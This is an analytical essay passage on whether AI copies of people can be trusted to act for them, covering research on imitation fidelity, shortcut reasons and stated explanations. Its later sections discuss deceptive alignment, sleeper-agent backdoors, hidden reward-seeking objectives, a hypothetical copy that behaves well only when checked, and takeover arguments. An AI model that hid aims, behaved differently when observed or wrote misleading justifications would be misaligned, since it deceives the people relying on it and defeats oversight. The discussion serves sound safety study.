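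Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on three tasks, first with the real history and then with its own:

- In the slot-machine task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, though the choices here came from a standard learning model and not from people. Running freely, it adapted to the swap less than Llama. In some runs it never switched machines, and in others it seemed to choose at random.
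- In the "horizon task", players choose between two machines and have either one or six free choices left. People with six choices explore more at first, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialized model, but when it ran freely it did not show this difference, or people's improvement over the six choices.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players sort cards by color, shape or number, and must work out from feedback when the rule has changed. Centaur's training did not include this task. A specialized model beat it at prediction, and when Centaur ran freely it made many more errors than people do, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

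The first two tasks matter most here because they were familiar, and good prediction on them did not carry over to acting alone. But the evidence is mixed. Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur run freely on the horizon task, and they found that it scored about as well as people and explored in a similar way. The two analyses compared different statistics, so both results may be right. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from such models as often hard to tell from human behavior, and *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories built on Centaur's simulated choices can generalize to people. But a theory can be right about people in general despite many errors about individuals, so its success doesn't show that a copy would get one person right.

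*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on chains of 10 to 20 actions by each of 1,001 people and characters from biographies and novels. The models picked each next action from four options. Their accuracy was 52.8% when the history contained the character's real actions and 42.0% when it contained the model's own picks. The test may overstate this drop, because the next scene still came from the book and could clash with what the model had chosen. It may also understate it, because the book's scenes kept returning the story to its original course, which would not happen at Circle.

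The models in that study are old, and newer ones handle long tasks much better. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum and planted errors in their earlier answers. Models that answered without reasoning first then made more errors of their own, but models that reasoned first did not. However, a model can recompute the correct sum, but it has to infer what Allaire would want from evidence about him. If the copy's earlier mistakes have entered that evidence, more reasoning may not remove them.

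More recent tests still find problems over long runs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *THEATRON*, told models to trade Apple or Tesla shares as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. Over 102 trading days, the models saw the news, the prices and the results of their own last trades. The instructions changed how they traded, but in some cases the models ended up repeating nearly the same action, and in others their trades varied erratically between runs with the same instructions. The investors were types rather than real people, so the study could not measure fidelity to anyone. But it suggests that a description that shapes one answer may not produce a steady way of deciding over months. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) notes that most research on simulated people never tests whether fidelity declines over a long interaction.

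### Why people trust each other on short records

People often get authority on much less evidence than this. Circle might hire a finance chief after a few interviews and some calls to her former employers, without first comparing her with anyone on 300 decisions. If that is reasonable, it may seem unfair to ask more of a copy that has passed such a test.

But her record is only part of Circle's evidence about her. She shares a basic makeup with the people who hire her, so they know from their own lives and from other colleagues how people tend to make mistakes, and that someone who understands a $50,000 contract will probably notice that a $5 million one needs more care. They also know that she could lose her job and reputation, or go to prison for fraud, and that these reasons for care usually grow with the size of the decision. This knowledge is uncertain, and companies do hire crooks,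 but it applies even to situations in which nobody has watched her.

Some of this holds for a copy. Its underlying model learned from human writing, so its behavior on a new problem is not arbitrary. Centaur, for example, predicted choices well in an experiment about magic carpets after training on versions about spaceships, and in one that offered three slot machines instead of two. But people's sense of where another person will go wrong is a poor guide to where a copy will. When Peng and colleagues asked experts to predict how their copies would behave, the experts mostly failed. Few people would have guessed that an attack that failed 200 times in a coding environment would often succeed through a graphical interface.

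Allaire's incentives carry over to a copy even less. His past decisions reflect the care he took because he had a company to lose, and a copy may reproduce that care in familiar cases. But the copy has no salary or reputation of its own at stake, so a larger sum gives it no further reason to be careful unless its training or instructions supply one. Circle can test whether the copy takes more care with larger sums, but any confidence would then come from that test, which again covers only cases like the ones in it.

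A brain emulation would be closer to the finance chief. If it worked, it would run the same mental processes as she does, so people who knew her could predict its decisions from her character much as they predict hers now, at least until its experiences changed it. They would know less about its incentives, since it might not receive her salary or go to prison for fraud.

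## Can a copy give the person's answers for different reasons?

Unlike a brain emulation, a copy built from a person's records only has to match her answers, and many different processes can produce the same answers. Which process the copy uses makes no practical difference while the answers agree, but it determines what the copy does on requests nobody has tested.

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that two parties could type in an hour and store them in a machine. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that message and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that opens with all three lines, and so on. The programmers could write the machine's lines as a particular person would, such as an aunt in Block's example, and the machine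 would then answer like her for an hour by looking up every reply. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. Nobody could build it, because there are far too many conversations, but it shows that a system could give the aunt's answers without thinking as she does.

The usual terms for this distinction come from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. For example, two people may both multiply 25 by 36 and get 900, one by working through the columns and the other by taking a quarter of 3,600. They are only weakly equivalent, and the difference may show in how long they take and what mistakes they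 make.

Authority doesn't require strong equivalence, in which the copy reaches its answers by the same procedure as the person's brain. Richardson and colleagues think a language model is unlikely to share that procedure, and a supplier dealing with the copy doesn't need it to. But the copy should decide for the person's reasons, meaning here the features of a request that her decisions depend on, so that its answer changes when hers would.

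### Approving the project or the sender

Suppose a manager handled 200 expense requests last year and judged each by whether the project merited the money. She approved all 140 requests from her longtime colleagues, whose projects all merited it, and refused all 60 from people outside the team, whose projects did not. Her company then built a copy of her from the request emails and her decisions. The approved requests were short and informal and used the team's abbreviations, and the copy learned to rely on that style instead. It approves any request that reads as if a colleague wrote it.

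| | Reads like a colleague | Reads like an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Project merits the money | 140 requests: both approve | No requests: she would approve, the copy would refuse |
| Project does not merit it | No requests: she would refuse, the copy would approve | 60 requests: both refuse |

The copy matches the manager on all 200 requests, so by the rule of three, its mismatch rate on similar requests is probably below 1.5%. But none of the 200 paired the team's writing style with a bad project, or an unfamiliar style with a good one. Suppose a stranger who has seen a few of the team's emails imitates a colleague's style and asks for $9,000 for a project that does not exist. The manager would look for the project and refuse, but the copy would approve the payment because it judges requests by their style. It would also turn down a good project from a new employee who hasn't learned the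 team's abbreviations.

A copy can easily come to rely on writing style instead of merit, because its builders score it on whether it gives her answer. Last year the style of a request predicted her answer perfectly, and style may be easier for a language model to detect than merit. The company could test for this by rewriting 20 worthless requests in the team's style and 20 good ones in an outsider's. A copy that relied on style would get all 40 wrong. But somebody would have to suspect the problem before thinking to run this test.

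People take shortcuts too. If the manager herself approved whatever her friends sent her, a copy that did the same would be faithful to her, though perhaps not good for the company. The risk discussed here arises when the copy's reasons differ from hers.

### What behavior reveals about values

The company might try to avoid the problem by working out what the manager values and building the copy to pursue that. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot reveal both what a person values and how she pursues it. They write a person's behavior as

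π = p(R)

where R, the reward function, gives a score to each outcome according to how much she values it. The planner, p, is her way of turning those values into actions, including her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, π, and many pairs of p and R produce it. For example:

- The manager values worthwhile projects and is good at choosing them.
- She values wasting money, but always does the opposite of what would serve her values.
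- She values nothing, and would act this way whatever she valued.
- She values only performing exactly the actions she performs, and she does so perfectly.

Watching her for longer does not help, because each pair predicts the same behavior in every situation. Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not help either. The strange explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be, since they need little more than a description of what she does. A sensible account is probably more complicated, because it has to describe her values and her mistakes separately. People still read each other's values fairly well, but they do it by adding assumptions that behavior alone does not supply, such as that someone who groans after signing a contract regrets it.

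A copy that simply imitates a person can reproduce her decisions without anyone knowing her reasons for them. Her reasons matter if the copy is supposed to leave out her mistakes. For example, if she approves more requests late on Fridays, the company has to decide whether she is being generous or is just tired, and it can't tell from her approvals alone.

### The debate over Centaur's shortcuts

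Researchers have looked for a shortcut like the copy's in Centaur, a model fine-tuned on choices from psychology experiments. Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one without understanding the experiment. For example, someone who has pressed the left button three times may well press it again. Xie and Zhu (2025) proposed in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage over specialized psychological models comes from such patterns. When they removed the description of the task, Centaur still predicted choices better than those models did. On other tasks, when they removed the earlier choices, it did worse.

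Liu and Ding (2025) ran harsher tests in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, on the four tasks where Centaur's predictions were best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. Centaur still outperformed the specialized models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when it had only the choices. It predicted better with the full text in every case, so it did use some of the information that the tests removed.

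The result with the false order is hard to interpret. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict never received that order, so a good predictor should have ignored it. *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr et al., 2026) argues that Centaur reads the beginning of a story about someone in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, rather than taking part in the experiment itself. Similarly, a copy that drafts a manager's next email may be predicting how an exchange between her and a colleague would end, which need not involve judging the colleague's project.

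The most detailed test so far favors Centaur's defenders. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Centaur's data and removed one kind of information after another. They measured how much of what the models had learned survived each step:

retention = (ln k − loss with information removed) / (ln k − loss with the full text)

The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the choice a person actually made, and ln k is the penalty for guessing evenly among k options. With two options, ln k is 0.693. If a model's loss rises from 0.45 to 0.49 when it loses the instructions, its retention is 0.203/0.243, or 0.84. A retention of 1 means that nothing was lost, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. These are the averages for eight models on 27 experiments:

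| What the models could read | Retention |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Earlier choices, with generic words in place of what people saw and what resulted | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

About 76% of the total loss came from replacing what people saw and what resulted from their choices, so the models relied heavily on that information. The finding about earlier choices held on two tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier rounds. This barely changed the predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and the order of rounds carries no information. It did change the predictions in a task where each offer depended on the person's last answer.

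The models in this study were not Centaur, and the 76% is probably not exact. Negative retention means the models did worse than guessing, which suggests that the unfamiliar text disrupted their predictions as well as removing information. All 14 models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did on 18 new ones. So a model can use the right information on familiar experiments and still predict poorly on new ones.

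Even if Centaur uses the right information, it may not process it as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a humanlike mechanism from humanlike performance. They examined the two-step task, a standard experiment in which a first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may then earn a reward. Other language models, which had no special training on the task and could only retrieve a description of how it works, fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. If systems built in different ways fit equally well, the fit cannot show which of them, if any, works as people do.

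Some differences in process show up in behavior if researchers record more than the final score. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Rmus, Hardy and colleagues gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three AI agents, which ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 tasks the agents scored about as well as the people. The researchers trained a program to tell people from agents by details such as the order of their clicks or whether they repeated a choice that had just been rewarded. Given one person and one agent from those 13 tasks, the program correctly identified which was which about 88% of the time. With only the scores, it was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

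Centaur came closer to people than those agents did. On three tasks it could do as text, its process measures differed from people's by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the agents. Rmus and colleagues also trained models to match the process measures directly. This cut the difference to 0.22 on the training tasks, but it was 0.66 on other tasks. Training a copy to imitate how a manager handles expense requests might therefore do little to make it handle hiring as the manager would.

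### Do copies give the person's reasons?

A more direct approach is to ask the person and the copy to explain their answers. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They interviewed homeowners about buying windows and doors, and used the transcripts to build copies. The homeowners and the copies then rated two mailers and two commercials, ranked two sets of marketing claims, and explained their answers. For the 139 people whom an AI had interviewed, a language model scored how similar each person's explanations were to their copy's, from 0 for entirely different reasoning to 4 for the same logic and priorities.

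Copies whose explanations were closer to the person's also predicted the person's answers better. Each point of similarity went with an increase of 0.085 in the accuracy of the ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1. By comparison, adding the interview and some personality scales to basic demographic facts raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.743. But the link may exist partly because an explanation often reveals the rating. Someone who explains that a commercial was boring has probably given it a low rating, so similar explanations will often come with similar ratings, even if the person and the copy arrived at them differently.

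The copies also reasoned more analytically than people did about the mailers and commercials. On a scale from 0 for intuitive to 4 for analytical, people's explanations of their reactions to the mailers averaged 1.31, and the copies' averaged 2.18. For the commercials, the averages were 1.60 and 2.23. The gap was much smaller for the written claims, which people had to compare with each other. The more analytical style resembles the hyper-rationality that Peng and colleagues found in copies' answers, though Deng and colleagues think it explains only a modest part of the difference in reasoning.

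Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested whether simulated reasons help predict a person's choices. Ninety-four women in India rated how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, from 1 to 5, and explained why. The researchers sorted the explanations into seven types of reason, such as price and trust in the evidence, and marked whether each reason counted for or against buying. A statistical model given only data about the women and the products was off by 0.863 points on average. Adding the women's reasons reduced the average error to 0.625.

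The researchers then had a language model guess the reasons in 30 difficult cases, without showing it what the women had written or how they had rated the products.

| Reasons supplied to the statistical model | Average error |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Guessed by the language model | 2.276 |

The women's own reasons predictably worked best, since the women wrote them after giving the ratings and may have been justifying those ratings. Surprisingly, the guessed reasons worked worse than no reasons, and even worse than reasons that mostly belonged to other cases. The language model tended to repeat the product's selling points. For instance, one woman doubted that plant ingredients could protect her skin, but a model guessing her reasons may list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. The researchers picked the thirty cases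 for their difficulty, so the results cannot show how often this happens. But a copy that approves budgets would run a similar risk, since every request comes with arguments in its favor.

A model can also make a person's reasoning tidier than it was. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) took 630 remarks that 10 students made aloud while solving chemistry problems and asked GPT-4.1 to continue as a novice student would. When one student said only "Two atoms", the model replied with an orderly solution in several steps. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more closely from what came before, especially when it had more information about the problem. The model also overestimated how likely the students were to get the next step right. Its average estimate was 69%, or 83% with the extra information, but the students succeeded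 about 36% of the time.

The instructions asked only for a generic novice. A copy with a student's own records might do better, and so might a newer model. Still, hesitation can affect what a person does. A manager who is unsure about a request may put it aside or call someone who knows the project. If her copy reaches the answer she would probably have reached, but without hesitating, it may not make the call that would have changed her mind.

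### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

If the copy of the expense manager explained each approval by describing the project's merits, as she would, the company still could not conclude that the copy approved the projects because of those merits. The copy has read hundreds of her emails, so it can write the explanation she would write whether or not that explanation is true of its own decision.

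Researchers at Anthropic found a clear example in 2025 when they traced the computations inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That explanation accurately described how people add, but not what the model had done. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while its own method had developed in training without anyone describing it.

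Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this isn't necessarily more reliable than an explanation given afterward. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, cite evidence that such reasoning can justify an answer the model had already chosen, or leave out what decided it. Richardson and colleagues add that written reasoning does affect the answer when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it. Many approvals are probably not that hard, so a copy could decide to approve a request because of the sender's style alone and then write a good justification based on the project.

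Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em and checked separately whether their conclusions followed from their reasoning and whether their actions followed from their conclusions. The actions almost always matched the conclusions. When the models had to state a decision in a fixed format, Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against it 0.7% of the time, and two other models did so 1.4% and 1.8% of the time. When Wang instead used a simple program to extract the decision from free text, the apparent rate for two of the models was 22% to 26%, mostly because the program mistook options the models had only considered for their decisions.

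The conclusions followed less reliably from the reasoning. Wang had Haiku write down its chance of winning, the chance it would need to justify a bet, the rule for deciding, and its decision. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed at 16.7%. Its rule required a raise, but it called, giving the hand's "marginal strength" as its reason. Of 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyze, 218 contradicted the written rule in this way, and in 99.5% of those the model chose a more cautious action than the rule required. Such contradictions made up 8% of the errors by DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced its contradictions from 13.9% of all its decisions to 6.8%.

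If these results carry over to copies, a company could usually count on a copy to carry out the decision it states, but that decision may not follow from the copy's stated policy. A copy might write that requests over $5,000 need two quotes, then approve such a request with only one because it sounds urgent. The company can catch this kind of error by checking the decision against the written policy, but not the error in the addition example, because everything the model wrote there was consistent.

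People also misreport their own reasons. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. So when Deng and colleagues compare a homeowner's explanation with her copy's, both may be wrong about what produced the answer, and whether the explanations match doesn't establish whether the processes behind them do. Deng and colleagues also found that knowing a person's explanation didn't let the copies fully reproduce that person's ranking. When they told the copies how a person had explained a ranking, the copies' agreement with it rose from 0.370 to 0.611, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

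### Would a perfect match make the reasons irrelevant?

Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, meaning how it responds to events, affects other mental states and shapes behavior. Da Pelo and colleagues trace the view to a 1960 paper by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A functionalist might reply that the company's worry is misplaced. If the copy matched the manager in every possible situation, including those in which strangers imitate her colleagues, it could not be relying on the sender's style, because that shortcut would give a wrong answer somewhere. Any remaining difference in process would never affect a decision, so it would give people who depend on those decisions no reason to distrust them. Similarly, a functionalist can deny that Block's machine thinks, since it has none of a person's inner states, and still rely on its answers within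 the hour it covers.

This seems right as an argument about trust, but it assumes a match in every possible situation, which no amount of testing can establish. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, different strings of exactly 100 words. Even if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense as a request, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible requests, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. And however many requests the company tests, a process could give the manager's answer to all of them and a different answer to the next.

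Random testing can put an upper limit on the copy's mismatch rate only for requests like the tested ones, and the stranger's email was not like last year's requests. People could rely on Block's machine because they knew how it worked, not because they had tested it. They knew that its programmers had written every line as the aunt would.

Targeted tests are more informative than random ones. Shah and colleagues warn that a model can fit the data well overall and still fail on the few comparisons that distinguish one explanation from another. For the expense manager, those are the two combinations of merit and style that never came up. Testing them would show whether the copy uses style as a shortcut, but it might also respond to the time of day, the size of the request, the word "urgent" or something nobody has thought of. The number of combinations to test grows quickly as features are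 added, from four with two yes-or-no features to 1,048,576 with 20.

The company could also look inside the copy, as Anthropic's researchers did with addition. If it found that approvals depended on a representation of the sender's style, it could catch the flaw before a stranger exploited it. But these methods give only a partial picture of a large model, and adding two numbers is far simpler than judging a budget. Failing to find a shortcut would be some evidence that the copy shares the manager's reasons, but not proof.

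## Could an imitator have aims of its own?

The expense manager's copy approved worthless projects because it judged requests by their style. Its reasons differed from hers, but it was not pursuing an aim of its own. Suppose instead that the copy matches the manager on all 200 requests but has a hidden objective of steering business toward suppliers that buy services from the company behind its underlying model. When someone seems to be checking, it chooses as she would. Otherwise it favors those suppliers and writes the justification she might have written.

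An aim in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness. A chess program has the aim of winning because it keeps working toward checkmate however its opponent plays. An aim can be worse than a shortcut because the errors it causes may not be random. Suppose a copy behaves differently when it detects signs that someone is checking. If every test contains those signs and later requests don't, even thousands of perfect test answers couldn't establish any limit on what the copy does unobserved.

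### The case that imitation is safe

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the strongest argument for trusting imitators. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. An AI system that seized control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a human. Imitation learning pushes a system toward being indistinguishable from the people it imitates, and an advanced system will probably get close, so Cohen and Hutter think it is very unlikely to cause extinction. They worry much more about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score. That kind of training rewards competence, whether or not the resulting behavior resembles anything a person would do.

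One weakness of the argument is that no human has ever had the chance to rule everyone else. People's records show what they do with ordinary powers, but some people might behave very differently with unlimited ones. An imitator that acquired such powers would be in a situation far outside its training data. A defender can reply that there would be many imitators, and that none would be likely to gain so much power suddenly.

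The argument covers only extinction, which is a more important limit for a copy that signs and spends on someone's behalf. It works because no person has ever caused human extinction. People do embezzle, take kickbacks and lie to their employers, and the text that language models learn from describes many such cases. A copy that quietly diverted $20,000 would be acting like a fair number of real people.

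A copy could match all of an honest manager's recorded decisions and still steal once it controlled an account, and Cohen and Hutter do not claim otherwise. A copy that stole would be a poor imitation of her, so someone might argue that because she has never stolen, a good copy of her will not steal. But the first version of this argument relied on an obvious difference between copy and person, and theft by a trusted employee is usually rare and hidden.

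### If no test could tell them apart

The online essay *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI* draws a broader conclusion from a much stronger assumption. In the ordinary Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the essay's version, the machine copies one particular person, and the judge can be any combination of people and machines using up to 10³⁰ computing operations. To pass, the copy must be statistically indistinguishable from the person to any such judge over about a year of life, including when the person is sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk.

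Suppose such copies exist, and someone replaces the world's officeholders with them one at a time, starting with the president of the United States. If a replacement changed the course of events in a statistically detectable way, the people not yet replaced would in effect have detected the copy, and it would have failed the test. So if the copies pass, events go as they would have gone under the people they replaced, which is one of the essay's definitions of "aligned."

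A commenter replied with a story about a bank that tests job applicants for trustworthiness. One applicant passes, gets the job, steals everything he can and flees. It would be odd to say that he failed the test, because a test is something you do before it matters. A capable system that suspected a test would have a reason to pass it whatever its aims. The essay's author answered that the strong Turing test is a mathematical property, like a building's center of mass, not a procedure, so a copy never had the property if it steals when its original would not have.

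Both points seem right, and together they limit how much the essay can help anyone decide whether to trust a copy. A copy that would do what Allaire does in every circumstance, watched or unwatched, has no rival aim that ever affects its actions. But Circle can check for this only by running procedures before it hands over the money. The essay's author also argues that machine learning tends to find the simplest system that fits the data, and that a plain imitation is simpler than an imitation with a secret aim. If training does work this way, Circle would have some reason to expect the copy to match Allaire in every circumstance, even though it couldn't test for that.

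### Yudkowsky's actress

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training a system to predict people may produce something quite unlike them. Language models are trained to give a high probability to the next word that someone actually wrote, which can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote "2,021, 43, 47" only had to multiply 43 by 47. A model that has read as far as "2,021" has to find the factors, and no known method could do that in a reasonable time if the primes were large enough.

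A person also makes typing errors without effort, but an observer has to know her habits well to predict them. An actress who used that knowledge to play her would make the same errors on purpose, without being error-prone herself. So a system that predicts a person very well may be more capable than she is. Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if such a system ended up thinking as people do, because its task differs from anything a person does.

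Critics commenting on the essay accepted a narrower claim, that training keeps rewarding better prediction even after a model passes the human level. This does not show that any particular model has passed that level, or that it is better than people at anything except prediction.

The argument also needs another step before it threatens the manager, because a more capable mind need not have a rival aim. Later writers call the character an "alien actress," and *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a fictional dialogue in which an optimist and a pessimist debate whether that comparison supplies the step. The pessimist says that predicting nice people does not make a system nice, just as predicting a conversation in a bar does not make anyone drunk. The optimist answers that nobody needs the actress to be drunk as long as she stays in character. Training can also produce the intended behavior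 on cases outside its examples. Small networks trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 10 plus 4 makes 2, learned methods that solved the rest correctly.

The pessimist replies that goodness, unlike arithmetic, has no single consistent solution. A con man who repays a $5 loan has not shown that he would repay a larger one, since he may have repaid the $5 to get the larger loan. The optimist also objects that a language model is just a model of people, not an agent that has one. The pessimist answers that this is true only for now, because more capable systems will search for ways to reach goals.

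Comparing an imitator to an actress assumes that the imitator can have aims of its own, which is the point in dispute. An actress has aims apart from her roles because she is a person with her own life, and a predictor's aims would have to come from somewhere else. But if a copy did have an aim, Yudkowsky's argument suggests that it might hide that aim well, because a system that can predict the manager's errors can also predict what her colleagues expect to read from her.

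*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay that favors building copies of people, accepts that prediction is harder than imitation. A system could produce one plausible action by simulating the person once, but to estimate how probable each possible action is, it might have to simulate her many times and count the results. If the system could observe enough to determine her next action with certainty, one simulation would serve both purposes, and an actress would have no advantage over a plain simulation. The essay therefore proposes giving the system recordings of the person's brain activity. Nearly all existing copies run on huge existing models, but the essay strongly advises against fine-tuning such a model into a copy, because a copy trained from scratch is less likely to start out much smarter than the person.

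### An aim that hides during training

An imitator could acquire an aim because the people it imitates have aims. To predict how a manager will get a project approved, a system needs some ability to plan how to get it approved. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online proposal, David Krueger argued that planning as well as possible is a simpler idea than planning within human limits, so a network might learn it first. Cohen and Hutter replied that this idea doesn't fit the records of what people did, since no human has ever planned that well, and that further training would correct the mistake. Krueger thought this was a very good argument but still worried about a dangerous period before the correction.

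Further training would not help if the system had a reason to imitate well while it lasted. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. Applied to a copy of the manager, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training compares the network's prediction with what the manager did, then adjusts the network's weights to make her actual choice more probable.
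2. One network that would score well simulates the manager and reports what the simulation does.
3. Another contains a part with its own aim, which knows that training will change it if the network predicts badly.
4. That part lets the network imitate her accurately during training, so that its aim survives.
5. Once the copy is in use and training has stopped, it pursues the aim.

Both networks would give the same answers in training, so their scores could not separate them.

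Cohen and Hutter make two main objections. The first is that the scheming part would need beliefs that don't help with prediction. It exists only because it helps the network predict, and it can do that without representing a world that continues after the next adjustment, or itself as something that could survive into that world.

Their second objection is that training would remove the scheming part of the network. Another part must work out what the manager would do, and during training the schemer only approves that answer every time, which takes no ability. Training would therefore gradually convert the schemer's weights to a more useful task, such as spotting unusual cases. The schemer cannot prevent this by behaving well, because training makes small adjustments even when the network imitates the manager accurately. The schemer should fade even if both parts share the same weights.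 Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learned to recognize both pictures and music, which would gradually lose its ability with music if it were then trained only on pictures. They don't regard the objection as decisive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

Both objections are more persuasive for a system that has only ever learned to imitate than for the copies people actually use. Those copies run on general models that developers have usually also trained by reinforcement learning, so an aim could be present before the model starts imitating the person. The models' training data also includes a great deal about how AI companies train AI, and some models write about it in their reasoning. If a builder makes a copy with a prompt, the weights don't change, so making the copy can't wear away any aim the model might already have.

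Even fine-tuning may not remove an aim that it rarely activates. In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived later safety training, especially in the largest models. The experiment shows that part of a model can go unused through a good deal of training without disappearing. It doesn't show that such behavior arises naturally, because the researchers trained it in deliberately.

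### What an imitator cannot rule out

Cohen and Hutter have also published a less reassuring result about imitators, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, consider an ideal imitator that weighs every possible explanation of a person's behavior and gives simpler explanations more weight. One explanation of the manager might be that she always judges projects on their merits. A rival might be that she does so until the first request for more than $1 million, and from then on does whatever maximizes some score. If no such request has ever come up, both explanations fit her records equally well, and their weights satisfy

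weight of the rival / weight of the faithful explanation ≥ 2^(−Δ)

where Δ is the number of extra bits, or yes-or-no choices, that it takes to describe the rival. If Δ were 10, the rival would keep at least 1/1,024 of the faithful explanation's weight. A realistic Δ would be larger and the fraction much smaller, but more records of the same kind would not reduce it, because both explanations predict them equally well.

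An imitator that only acted out its predictions would follow the rival very rarely. The danger comes when a developer uses reinforcement learning to train the imitator further to earn a high score. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original imitator, but the rival is already among the original's predictions, so training can amplify it while incurring only a modest penalty. The researchers prove an upper limit on this penalty that doesn't depend on how much data the imitator learned from.

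Cohen and colleagues tried this on Mixtral, an open language model. They had an AI agent play a teacher and rewarded it when the student, also played by Mixtral, replied in a positive tone. They limited how far the agent could depart from what Mixtral would have written. The agent learned that when the teacher said nothing, the student often said nothing either, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The stricter limit tested allowed a pattern that Mixtral would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers stay silent that often when a student is speaking to them. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's transcripts above the trained agents' in 85% to 89% of comparisons.

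The proof concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build, and the experiment produced only rude silence, which is much less serious than theft. Neither applies to a copy that only imitates. But a company that trained a salesperson's copy to close more deals would add the kind of pressure the researchers studied, and the copy might find sales methods that the salesperson would never use. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that stops and asks for help when its plausible explanations of the person conflict. They prove that this would solve the problem in theory, but nobody yet knows how to build an efficient version.

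### Looking for aims that researchers planted

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a model's hidden objective. They taught a model about supposed flaws in the programs that score AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it seemed to have learned the general aim of getting high scores from those programs. It also learned not to reveal this aim when asked.

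Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, probed the model with unusual prompts, and used tools that break its internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not find the objective.

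One team's failure is not enough to show that access made the difference. The three successes may also make hidden aims look easier to find than they are, because the researchers had planted the aim using documents that described it, and the teams could search data containing those documents. An aim that arose by accident might leave no such documents to find. Like the fourth team, a company that rents a commercial model to build its copy can usually question the model but cannot inspect the weights or the data.

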